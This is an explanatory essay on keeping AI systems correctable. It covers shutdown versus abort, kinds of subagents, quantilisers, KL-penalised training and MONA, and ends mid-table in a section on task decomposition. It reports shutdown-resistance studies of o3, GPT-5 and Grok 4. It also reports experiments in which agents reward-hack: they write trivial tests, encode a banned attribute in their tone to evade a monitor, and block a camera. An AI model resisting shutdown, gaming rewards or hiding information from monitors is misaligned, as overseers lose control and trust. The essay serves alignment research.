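# Subagent architectures and abortability: whether softly optimising subagents can keep a powerful AI system correctable

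## Background: shutdown, abort and three kinds of subagent

In a subagent architecture, several smaller agents, called subagents, jointly produce an AI system's behaviour, each with its own goal or task. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their operators intend, propose such architectures to keep a very capable system *corrigible*, meaning that it does not resist when its operators shut it down or change its goals. The proposals rely on two properties that designers might give the subagents. An abortable subagent lets people stop its work midway and wind down what it has started. A soft optimiser settles for a good enough action after a limited search instead of looking for the highest-scoring action available. It is an open question whether the whole system inherits these properties from its subagents, and the question matters because a capable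 agent has, by default, a reason to resist correction.

### Why a maximiser resists being stopped

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action. An expected utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

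Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to such an agent and that being shut down before the end is worth 0. The operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.2, and the agent can disable the button, which reduces the value it gets by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, while disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. It does this because a stopped agent does not finish its task, not because it fears death or bears the operators ill will. The agent will disable the button whenever it would lose less by doing so than the probability of shutdown times the value of the task, which here is 2. If the task were worth 1,000, that threshold would be 200.

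One could try to fix this by making shutdown worth something to the agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that this value can be neither too low nor too high. If shutdown is worth *s*, leaving the button alone yields 8 + 0.2*s*, so the agent still disables the button whenever *s* is below 5. If *s* is 20, leaving the button alone yields 12, but spending 1 to get the button pressed for certain yields 19. An agent that cannot reach its own button might then deliberately do harm so that its operators press it. If *s* is 10, which is what the agent could have earned by carrying on, leaving the button alone yields 10 and either kind of interference yields 9.

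That works in a toy case where everyone knows the 10 in advance. In practice, the value of continuing changes as the agent acts and learns. For example, an agent that wins the lottery suddenly has much more to lose from shutdown. Utility indifference keeps adjusting the compensation to match, but it has its own problems with the agents that a system builds.

Another fix is to penalise the agent for deception or for blocking the button. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, because the incentive remains and the agent now has reason to search for ways of influencing its operators that the penalty's wording does not cover. The designers have built a machine that runs this search, even if they expect it to fail. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread, when the toaster should be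 redesigned.

### The 2015 desiderata

According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself and creates new systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

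For the narrower problem of a shutdown button they list five things that a utility function should achieve:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause anyone else to press it.
4. The agent builds subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
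5. Otherwise the agent maximises the ordinary utility function that its programmers wrote, which may contain mistakes.

They knew of no utility function that meets all five. The fourth and fifth are in tension, because making every new machine obey the button takes time and effort that an agent purely maximising its ordinary utility would rather use for the task. Requiring obedience above all else does not solve the problem, because the agent might then pour resources into checking and rechecking that it can still shut down.

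The button is a toy model, which Soares and colleagues wanted to be simple enough for proofs. They did not expect anyone to add one to a real system. Later work has produced other formal targets. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define a variant of corrigibility called "shutdown instructability" and show that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, retention of human autonomy and avoidance of harm to the user.

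### Observing the button and setting the button

Any scheme that compensates an agent for shutdown depends on how much the agent would have gained if nobody had pressed the button. There are two ways to calculate this amount, and they can give very different results.

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Under one version of utility indifference, the agent ranks its options by expected utility *given that the button is unpressed*. Watching scores 5, but building the arm scores 10, because with the arm in place the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

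The do() operator, a notation from the theory of causal models, expresses the other calculation. Writing do(unpressed) means that someone reaches into the situation from outside and holds the button up, whatever the coin and the arm do. The button's state then carries no news about the coin:

- P(heads | unpressed) = 1 with the arm in place, because the agent learns something from observing the button.
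- P(heads | do(unpressed)) = 0.5 with or without the arm, because the intervention cuts the link between coin and button.

Under do(unpressed) both options score 5, so the agent will not build the arm if doing so would lower its score even slightly. Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning of this general kind might fix the problem, and left the details to later work.

### Shutdown and abort

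Shutdown means the system stops acting, though anything it has already started may continue. Abort means the system stops and anything it has started also winds down, with little lasting effect on the world.

The difference is easy to miss with a program on a single computer, which can save its state and switch off. Soares and colleagues ask what should happen if the agent is halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down what it has built, some parts of the agent have to keep running for hours or days after the order to stop. Yudkowsky, in *Abortable plans* (2016), makes the same distinction with a car-painting AI whose self-copying nanomachines carry on after the AI has switched off.

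Even a simple goal of being shut down can go wrong. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes an AI that obeys its shutdown button but first creates another agent to make sure it stays off. That agent then takes over all the matter in the universe to guard against a remote chance of reactivation. The entry suggests, as "better yet", a utility function for aborting, under which the AI would also safely undo its earlier plans and actions.

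### Three kinds of subagent

Soares and colleagues, like Arbital, use "subagent" for something that an AI system builds and sends out into the world. Other writers use the word for a component inside a system, or for one worker among many. These are different things:

- An *internal subagent* is a part of one system's decision procedure that has its own goal. A planner and a critic that share control of a single robot are internal subagents.
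- A *delegated agent* is an agent to which the system's designers assign one subtask, such as one stage of a long engineering project.
- A *created agent* is an agent that the system itself builds or launches. Copies and successors of the system count.

Arguments that hold for one kind of subagent often fail for another. It is fair to argue that cutting the power will stop internal subagents, since they run inside the machine that loses power, but this won't stop a created agent on a rented server that the operators don't know about. The argument that agents won't prepare a takeover if each plans only one day ahead has some force for delegated agents, because the designers choose the horizon. But a created agent's horizon is chosen by the system that built it, and that system needs a reason to keep the horizon short.

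Arguments about created agents can also be misapplied to internal subagents. One such argument is that a capable agent will build only helpers that share its goal, since any other helper would get in its way. Whether or not this is true of created agents, it doesn't apply to internal subagents, because designers may give them conflicting goals on purpose so that they can check each other.

### Task-directed AI

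Much of the thinking about limited subagents began with a proposal to limit the whole system. In *Task AGI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, describes an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad, roughly human-level or greater ability) that carries out a series of human orders. Each order is limited in scope, so the system needs only bounded effort and resources to fulfil it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. Yudkowsky (2016) reports in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that by March 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on the idea.

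A task-directed system can ask its user questions before and during a task, if it notices when an order is ambiguous. It may also need less power. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that activities of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive resources, so designers can aim to avoid running a dangerous search at all instead of trying to guarantee that it returns the right answer. He also names two obstacles. More power is useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire it throughout the system. Particular abilities also often follow from more general ones, which makes it hard to withhold one ability and keep the rest.

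*Limited AGI* extends the idea from the AI's task to its internal parts. It proposes that the AI should try to do only a bounded amount "at every level of internal organization".

### The lists of 2022

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (June 2022), Yudkowsky challenged other researchers to write design principles for a bounded AI before he published his own. (A "tag" is one author's turn in a co-written story.) He claimed to have invented nearly all the known principles of this kind, naming as exceptions myopia and Jessica Taylor's quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from the better part of a reference set of actions. His own list appeared in a fantasy novel, where the civilisation of dath ilan has worked out how to build a limited AI, the "Thing", in case an emergency ever requires one. A reader later reposted the text as *corrigibility at some small length by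 dath ilan*.

The summary at its end has fourteen entries, several of which are rules for parts of the Thing. Under "taskishness", the Thing's work is bounded in space, time, knowledge and effort, and so is each subtask within it. A component looks for ten examples rather than all of them, and thinks until it has a plan or five minutes have passed. Under mild optimisation, each part of the Thing accepts an adequate solution to a problem whose model it has learned, and stops there instead of looking for the best one. This is because a hard search pushes the solution to an extreme of the space of possibilities, and making a solution extreme on one measure makes its other qualities extreme too.

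Another rule is that the AI should keep its impact low, but pursue this goal only mildly. An AI that tried to make its impact *as small as possible* might freeze the universe in place, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure that the patient dies, so that the cure changes nothing.

The list includes all three kinds of subagent. The internal subagent is a separate questioner that answers yes or no when asked whether a plan has long-range effects. It may have somewhat more cognitive power than the plan-builder, but the plan-builder must not use the questioner's answers to shape its plans. The delegated agents are separate instances of the Thing, each of which handles one stage of a job and does not look beyond the end of that stage. Yudkowsky illustrates created agents with the enchanted broom that floods the workshop. An off-switch that stops one broom is little help if that broom has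 already animated others without switches. So every design and strategy that the Thing produces must also contain an off-switch, and operators must be able to abort them one by one or all together, with low impact from then on.

The list gives reasons for many of its rules but no argument that a system is limited if all its parts obey them. For the brooms, it gives a separate rule rather than an argument that mild parts make them safe.

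Jan Kulveit's fifteen-point reply to the challenge, which *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* later expanded, relies more on external checks. It includes small, fast watchdog systems that react to unusual behaviour, tripwires, adversarial testing of plans, and a penalty for each step of reasoning that rises steeply as the reasoning continues. It also includes an AI whose final goal is not to exist, and whose simplest way to reach that goal involves doing the task. Another participant objected that a strong AI of this sort might destroy the world to stop anyone from rebuilding the AI, which is much the same failure as in the Arbital entry on shutdown.

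Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that lists were useful. He wanted to know what makes a system corrigible, and he offered an idea about why corrigibility might be a natural category. When operators ask an AI to turn off, they will rate it highest if it also shuts down its other systems (an abort), lower if it turns off but leaves a mess (a mere shutdown), and lower still if it resists and fails. But if it resists and succeeds, it can prevent a low rating, so its score goes back up. High scores therefore lie in two separate regions with lower scores between them. When pressed, Christiano conceded that he could not write down a description in which the two regions stay separate in the full space of possible behaviours. If an AI can move from one region to the other without passing through low scores, those scores are not much of a barrier, so the idea is suggestive but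 gives designers little to build on.

Yudkowsky has become less hopeful about corrigibility. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, an online supplement to his and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats it as a concept for researchers many decades from now. According to the supplement, trying to make an AI both very capable and very corrigible will probably break one property or the other.

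### A narrower shutdown problem

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the standard arguments prove less than their proponents suppose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) starts from Thornley's three-part version of the problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad ties the problem to particular circumstances, replaces the button with any request to shut down, and drops the ban on causing such requests, since an agent on course for disaster perhaps *should* encourage people to stop it. For arguments about existential risk, he says, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to existential catastrophe. In those circumstances, the agent must honour shutdown requests and must not try to prevent people from making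 them.

In the comparison of 8 against 9, the agent learned nothing from its operators, but a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose that after the request the agent sees a one in ten chance that finishing the task brings a disaster worth −100. Finishing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so shutdown, worth 0, is better. Thorstad illustrates this with his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to.

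The reversal works only if the agent's utility function counts the disaster as a loss. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent whose utility function would not. An agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction will study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. Thorstad replies that such indifference to what people want is a strong assumption, and that anyone who relies on it has to defend it.

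Thorstad is similarly unconvinced by experiments. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs so that they could keep solving maths problems. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. No catastrophe was at stake, and Thorstad cites follow-up work in which clearer instructions removed the resistance entirely. These are fair reasons not to read too much into one study, but they are weaker as reassurance, because a model's compliance when a maths problem is at stake doesn't test how it would behave in a catastrophic case either.

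Thorstad also sets aside deception, the repair of safety measures and the preservation of control as a system evolves, so his criticism does not affect the fourth desideratum, which concerns created agents. The focus on catastrophe also has a practical drawback, since operators will often want to stop a system before anyone knows whether a catastrophe is coming.

Thorstad, Thornley and the 2015 paper all give the agent some other goal to pursue while nobody is stopping it. Max Harms of MIRI argues instead, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, that corrigibility should be the system's only goal.

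## Limiting how hard a single agent optimises

Harms's proposal would change the system's goal. Another approach leaves the goal as it is, mistakes included, and limits how hard the system pursues it.

Programmers can usually write down only a proxy, a rough stand-in for what they want. The proxy and the real goal mostly agree on ordinary actions, but the highest-scoring action is rarely ordinary. For example, an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market may score best with a plan that crashes the market. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It worries them because a proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and then fail suddenly when optimisation gets stronger. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) goes further, arguing that under strong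 optimisation, higher proxy scores plausibly go with worse outcomes for the developers by default.

If most of the harm comes from the highest-ranked actions, an agent that selects less strongly should cause harm less often. Such an agent might accept any action that is good enough, pick at random from the better actions, incur a penalty for unusual behaviour, or plan only a short way ahead.

### Satisficing

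The idea of a satisficer goes back to Herbert Simon in 1956. A satisficer has a utility function and a threshold, and takes the first action it finds that clears the threshold. Its choice can therefore depend heavily on the order in which it considers actions, which the rule doesn't specify. Suppose a satisficer has to halve the number of deaths from cancer. A better treatment would clear the threshold, but so would another fatal disease that kills the patients before the cancer does, and the satisficer will spread the disease if it finds that plan first. A very high threshold makes this problem worse, because drastic plans may be the only ones that clear it.

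A satisficer might also build an expected utility maximiser, since a maximiser is good at meeting thresholds. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilisation, calls this an obvious objection to satisficing.

### How a quantiliser chooses

Taylor's quantiliser, which she set out in *Quantilizers* (2016), makes the choice among good enough actions random in a controlled way. It needs a set of possible actions, a utility function, a fraction *q*, and a base distribution γ, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. The agent then

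1. ranks the actions by expected utility, best first;
2. goes down the ranking, adding up the probabilities that γ gives to the actions, until the total reaches *q*;
3. picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities under γ.

If the last action would take the total past *q*, the agent counts only enough of that action's probability to reach *q*. When several actions tie at the cut-off, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to γ.

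With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution γ. As *q* approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions that γ allows. An easy way to approximate *q* = 0.1 is to draw 1,000 actions from γ, score them all, and pick one of the best 100 at random.

The procedure gives a bound on harm. Let Q(*a*) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action *a*. The actions that it keeps have a total probability of *q* under γ, so it must divide each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 1. The actions that it drops get 0. For every action, then,

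Q(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 be any cost that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and summing over all actions gives

Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The left side is the expected cost of running the quantiliser, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of acting from the base distribution. A 10% quantiliser therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 1% quantiliser at most 100 times. The programmers don't need to know what the cost is or which actions carry it, which makes the bound attractive when they suspect they have forgotten something.

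Taylor also showed that no other strategy that meets this bound for every possible cost achieves a higher expected utility. The cost might fall entirely on any one action, so a strategy that meets the bound can't give any action *a* a probability above γ(*a*)/*q*. The quantiliser maximises expected utility within this limit by giving actions their full allowance, starting with the highest-utility action, until the probabilities add up to 1.

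### A thousand plans

Suppose there are 1,000 plans, all equally likely under the base distribution. One is catastrophic but scores highest because of a flaw in the proxy. The other 999 are harmless, with true values spaced evenly between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Chance of the catastrophic plan | Average value of the harmless plans it may pick |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator (*q* = 1) | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10% quantiliser | 1% | 0.95 |
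| 1% quantiliser | 10% | 0.996 |
| Maximiser | 100% | none picked |

The 10% quantiliser chooses among the best 100 plans, one of which is the catastrophe. It gets most of the benefit of selection at ten times the imitator's risk. Going from 10% to 1% adds less than 0.05 to the average value and multiplies the risk by ten again. Demski and Garrabrant worry that operators will be tempted to keep lowering *q* because performance seems to improve, until the system fails, possibly all at once. If the average error under the base distribution is *c* and the operators can accept an expected error of *r*, they should set *q* to *c*/*r*, but they need an estimate of *c* first. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies quantilising agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong, but leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust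 its own threshold as it goes.

The same arithmetic applies to the shutdown button, which a maximiser disables whenever it gains by doing so. If a human in the agent's position would disable the button one time in 10,000, a 10% quantiliser does so at most one time in 1,000, however valuable the task is. The quantiliser still ranks disabling the button above leaving it alone, so the operators' protection depends on how rarely people would disable it.

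A 1% risk of catastrophe is also high for a single decision. If an agent makes 100 such decisions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games, and several quantilisers working together raise a similar problem.

### Choosing the base distribution

The bound is only a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, so the base distribution must already be safe. It must also contain the plans people want. Suppose a human would come up with a certain new drug once in a billion tries. A quantiliser would choose that drug at least half the time only if *q* were no larger than two in a billion, and the bound would then allow at least 500 million times the base distribution's expected cost. Quantilisers suit tasks people can already do fairly well, and are much less useful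 for tasks where people would want a superhuman system.

It is also unclear where a distribution over human actions would come from. A very accurate predictor of one person might put nearly all its probability on a single action, leaving the quantiliser nothing to select from. A less accurate predictor spreads its probability more widely, but some of that spread is prediction error.

A further condition is that *c* must never be negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true goal into the part the programmers wrote down and a hidden part they left out. If the hidden part can only lower the true score, and on average lowers it by at most *k* in the human demonstrations, a quantiliser's expected true score is at least its expected proxy score minus *k*/*q*. No strategy has a better guarantee in that case.

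The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can also be hugely positive. Imagine that half of all ordinary human actions do 1,000 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 1,000 units of unnoticed harm. The average is zero and the demonstrations look safe, but if the proxy favours the harmful half, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 keeps all the harm and discards all the good. Carey proves that when the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This matters for powerful agents, whose actions can have very large effects in both directions. In a forum post of the same year, *When to use quantilization*, he concludes that quantilising is worthwhile when some fairly common actions do much better than the average demonstration, and that imitation is better otherwise.

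His experiments bear this out to some extent. He took three simulated games and gave the agent a misleading proxy, or left out something the designer cared about:

- In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded the agent for being far to the right, when the real aim was to reach the finish quickly.
- In Hopper, it rewarded a simulated robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and travel.
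- In Video Pinball, it was the game's own score, which an agent can push up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that the designer was supposed not to want.

Carey used 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings of people playing three games, and trained networks called quantilisers to imitate the recordings that scored best on the proxy. In all three games, the quantilisers got a higher true score than a conventional reinforcement learner, which got a high proxy score but a poor true score.

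Plain imitation of all the recordings was harder to beat. A 1% quantiliser clearly did better than imitation in Hopper, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only one of the three in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The networks only approximated the quantiliser that the theorem describes, which may explain the gap, but any practical system would have that problem too.

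### Whether a quantiliser stays a quantiliser

A satisficer might build a maximiser, but Taylor argues that this action may be very unlikely under the base distribution. If people almost never hand a decision over to a maximiser, a quantiliser will seldom do so either, even though the maximiser would score very well.

That works only to the extent that building a strong optimiser is unusual in the base distribution. An agent that does software engineering would probably have a base distribution drawn from software engineers, who write and launch optimising programs as part of their job. Building a strong optimiser would not be unusual among their actions.

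Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that a quantiliser "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents. Its utility function scores outcomes in the world and doesn't favour successors that select weakly. The bound still covers the decision to build a successor, because that is itself an action, but it doesn't limit how the successor selects its own actions. A quantiliser therefore doesn't meet the fourth desideratum of the 2015 paper, that created agents should be correctable too, unless its designers add something else.

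### A penalty for departing from the base distribution

Developers of language models already use a different limit. They start with a model that predicts human text and train it further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviours that earn more reward. They subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence multiplied by a constant β. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's actions.

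Maximising expected reward minus this penalty has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(R(*y*)/β),

where R(*y*) is the reward for output *y*. The best policy is the base policy, with each output's probability raised exponentially according to its reward.

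A quantiliser's choice depends only on how plans rank, but with a KL penalty the size of the scores also matters. Suppose that in the 1,000-plan example the harmless plans score 0 and the catastrophic one scores 10. With β = 2, the agent chooses the catastrophe 13% of the time. If the proxy's error doubles, so that the catastrophe scores 20, that rises to 96%. A 10% quantiliser chooses it 1% of the time in both cases. The KL penalty therefore gives less protection the more the proxy overrates a catastrophic plan.

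It does guarantee that anything with zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability the agent moves in total, is much worse in this respect. An agent under that limit moves as much probability as it is allowed onto the highest-scoring actions, even if its base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

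The main result concerns base policies that only imitate a human. An agent can stay close to such a policy without staying close to the human. For example, a human may be certain never to do some terrible thing X, while an imitator with limited data gives X a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that copies this imitator exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the human.

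Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is severe for an idealised imitator that considers every computable theory of how its human demonstrators behave and gives more weight to theories that can be programmed in fewer bits. Roughly, the proof starts by adding a clause such as "after event E, act so as to get nearly the maximum reward" to any one of these theories. If the clause takes Δ extra bits, the new theory starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the old one. Until E happens, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of training data can separate them. Once E happens, the imitator has to give some probability to reward-seeking behaviour, and an agent can switch to that behaviour with a one-off increase of about Δ bits in its KL divergence from the imitator.

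More training data hardly helps, because there is always another simple event that has not happened yet. With more data, the number of bits needed to describe the simplest unseen event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent with a fixed KL budget for its lifetime could wait for such an event.

To see whether anything similar happens in real models, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. The teacher's reward was another model's score, from 0 to 1, of how positive each reply sounded. The agent had a KL divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. For comparison, a quantiliser is ln(1/*q*) nats from its base distribution, which is 2.3 nats for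 *q* = 10%. Ten nats corresponds to picking from the top 1 in 22,026.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and a conversation can fit many such replies if both sides stay silent. The agent used much of its budget early to start the silence, and continuing it added very little divergence. With 10 nats, it tried the same thing with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of cases and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. The agent was no less silent in longer conversations, even though the same budget then allowed less divergence per word. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per word.

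The teacher's silence in the experiment is far less serious than a system escaping its operators. Cohen and colleagues say that current models are too weak to show the failure their theorem describes, and that the experiment confirms only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can push an imitator into simple behaviour that its human demonstrators would rarely show, with only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. This is a reason for caution about very small values of *q* in quantilisers, since a large *q* limits how much the agent can amplify the imitator's mistakes.

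As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible theories about the human demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. If the true theory is in the set, the imitator never rates an action as more likely than the human does, so staying close to the imitator guarantees staying at least as close to the human. The probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a rough approximation where a mistake could be catastrophic.

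### Short horizons and MONA

An agent can also optimise hard but only over a short period. The short-time-horizon agent in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) plans only N steps ahead, though it acts indefinitely. Mistakes in its reward function about events that can happen only in the far future have no immediate effect on safety. But the agent also won't prepare for benefits that arrive more than N steps ahead, as many useful tasks require.

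In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to get round this by letting a human supply the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later point. MONA strengthens an action only for the reward at that step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

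MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs two or more steps to earn high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, because each lies on a causal path from its present action to the total reward it maximises. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer, but it gains nothing by preparing a reward hack for later.

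They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings and gave both methods the same rewards. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, and had two steps each.

In the programming task, the agent wrote ten test cases for a problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden, thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

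In the loan task, the agent first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. By design, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent soon stopped triggering the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not change. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

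The third setting was a grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could collect the reward twice. An agent that planned one step ahead using approval pushed in one box as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

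These experiments are small, and their settings were designed to reward cheating. Farquhar and colleagues told the programming model that it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve. A fourth setting, in which two agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training did not produce stable collusion for MONA to prevent. Still, the comparison isolates the effect of the horizon well, since both methods had the same information and rewards.

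This benefit is easily lost. In one variation of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished the job and approval was based on how well the result scored. The agent learned to pass hidden hints to the copy. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer before it is carried out.

MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the agent could skip the problem and write a program that returns the expected answers. A strong agent might do something dangerous in a single step, such as launching another agent, so designers would have to make the steps small enough to rule that out. Farquhar and colleagues do not know how small that is for a system far more capable than people. The method also removes only the incentive that training provides for multi-step tricks. An agent may still stumble on a long trick whose first stage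 happens to be rewarded immediately, or it may have learned a tendency to cheat elsewhere.

### What the limits cost

MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval is perfect. If approval is based on how well a human expert would do from each point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. In practice, the overseer's foresight limits how well the agent can do. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought monitoring was enough for those systems.

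Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published three months later in April 2025, is more critical of satisficers and quantilisers. It argues that their benefits are unlikely to justify their drawbacks, because weaker optimisation restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, even where the proxy is sound. It acknowledges that short-horizon training has drawbacks too, but describes approval as a promising way to reduce them. *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, likewise describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

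DeepMind's judgement is a forecast rather than a measurement. DeepMind also says in the same document that most of these methods have not been tested in frontier systems. It names MONA as the notable exception, but MONA's own test was on a small model. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, not with a quantiliser. The argument about lost performance is still plausible, and the example of the 1,000 plans helps to show when it applies. There, moving from the 10% quantiliser to the 1% quantiliser gained less than 0.05, because many plans were nearly as good as the best. In a task where only one plan in a million works, a 10% quantiliser would almost always fail.

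As a partial answer, Taylor suggested quantilising to keep impact low only within a chosen domain. MONA is also selective, but it limits only planning across steps and leaves optimisation within each step at full strength. A designer could in principle add a quantiliser to weaken the search within each step, where MONA offers no protection, but the combined system would have the drawbacks of both methods.

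## Dividing a large task among limited agents

An agent with a limited search or planning horizon can't do many large jobs on its own. People have limits too, but companies build factories by dividing the work among them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could reach even superhuman ability in the same way, by delegating one bounded task to each of many agents.

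### A factory in bounded steps

Suppose a company wants a factory that can make 10,000 heat pumps a year. If it gave one agent that goal and three years to achieve it, the agent would have the usual reason to resist shutdown. In the arrangement below, which follows Drexler's later writing, no AI agent has the factory as its goal. The times are illustrative.

| Role | What it knows | How long it runs | Who can stop it |
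|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers (AI agents) | The brief, the site survey and a library of past designs | An afternoon | The engineer who started them |
| Critics (AI agents) | One plan and one question about it, such as fire safety | An hour | The same engineer |
| Choosers (people) | The plans, the critics' reports, and forecasts of cost and risk | As long as they need | The company's board and the planning authority |
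| Builders (AI-controlled machines) | One work order and its drawings | Until they finish the step or run out of time | The site manager |
| Monitors (AI agents) | The plan and the latest measurements from the site | A few minutes after each step | The site manager |

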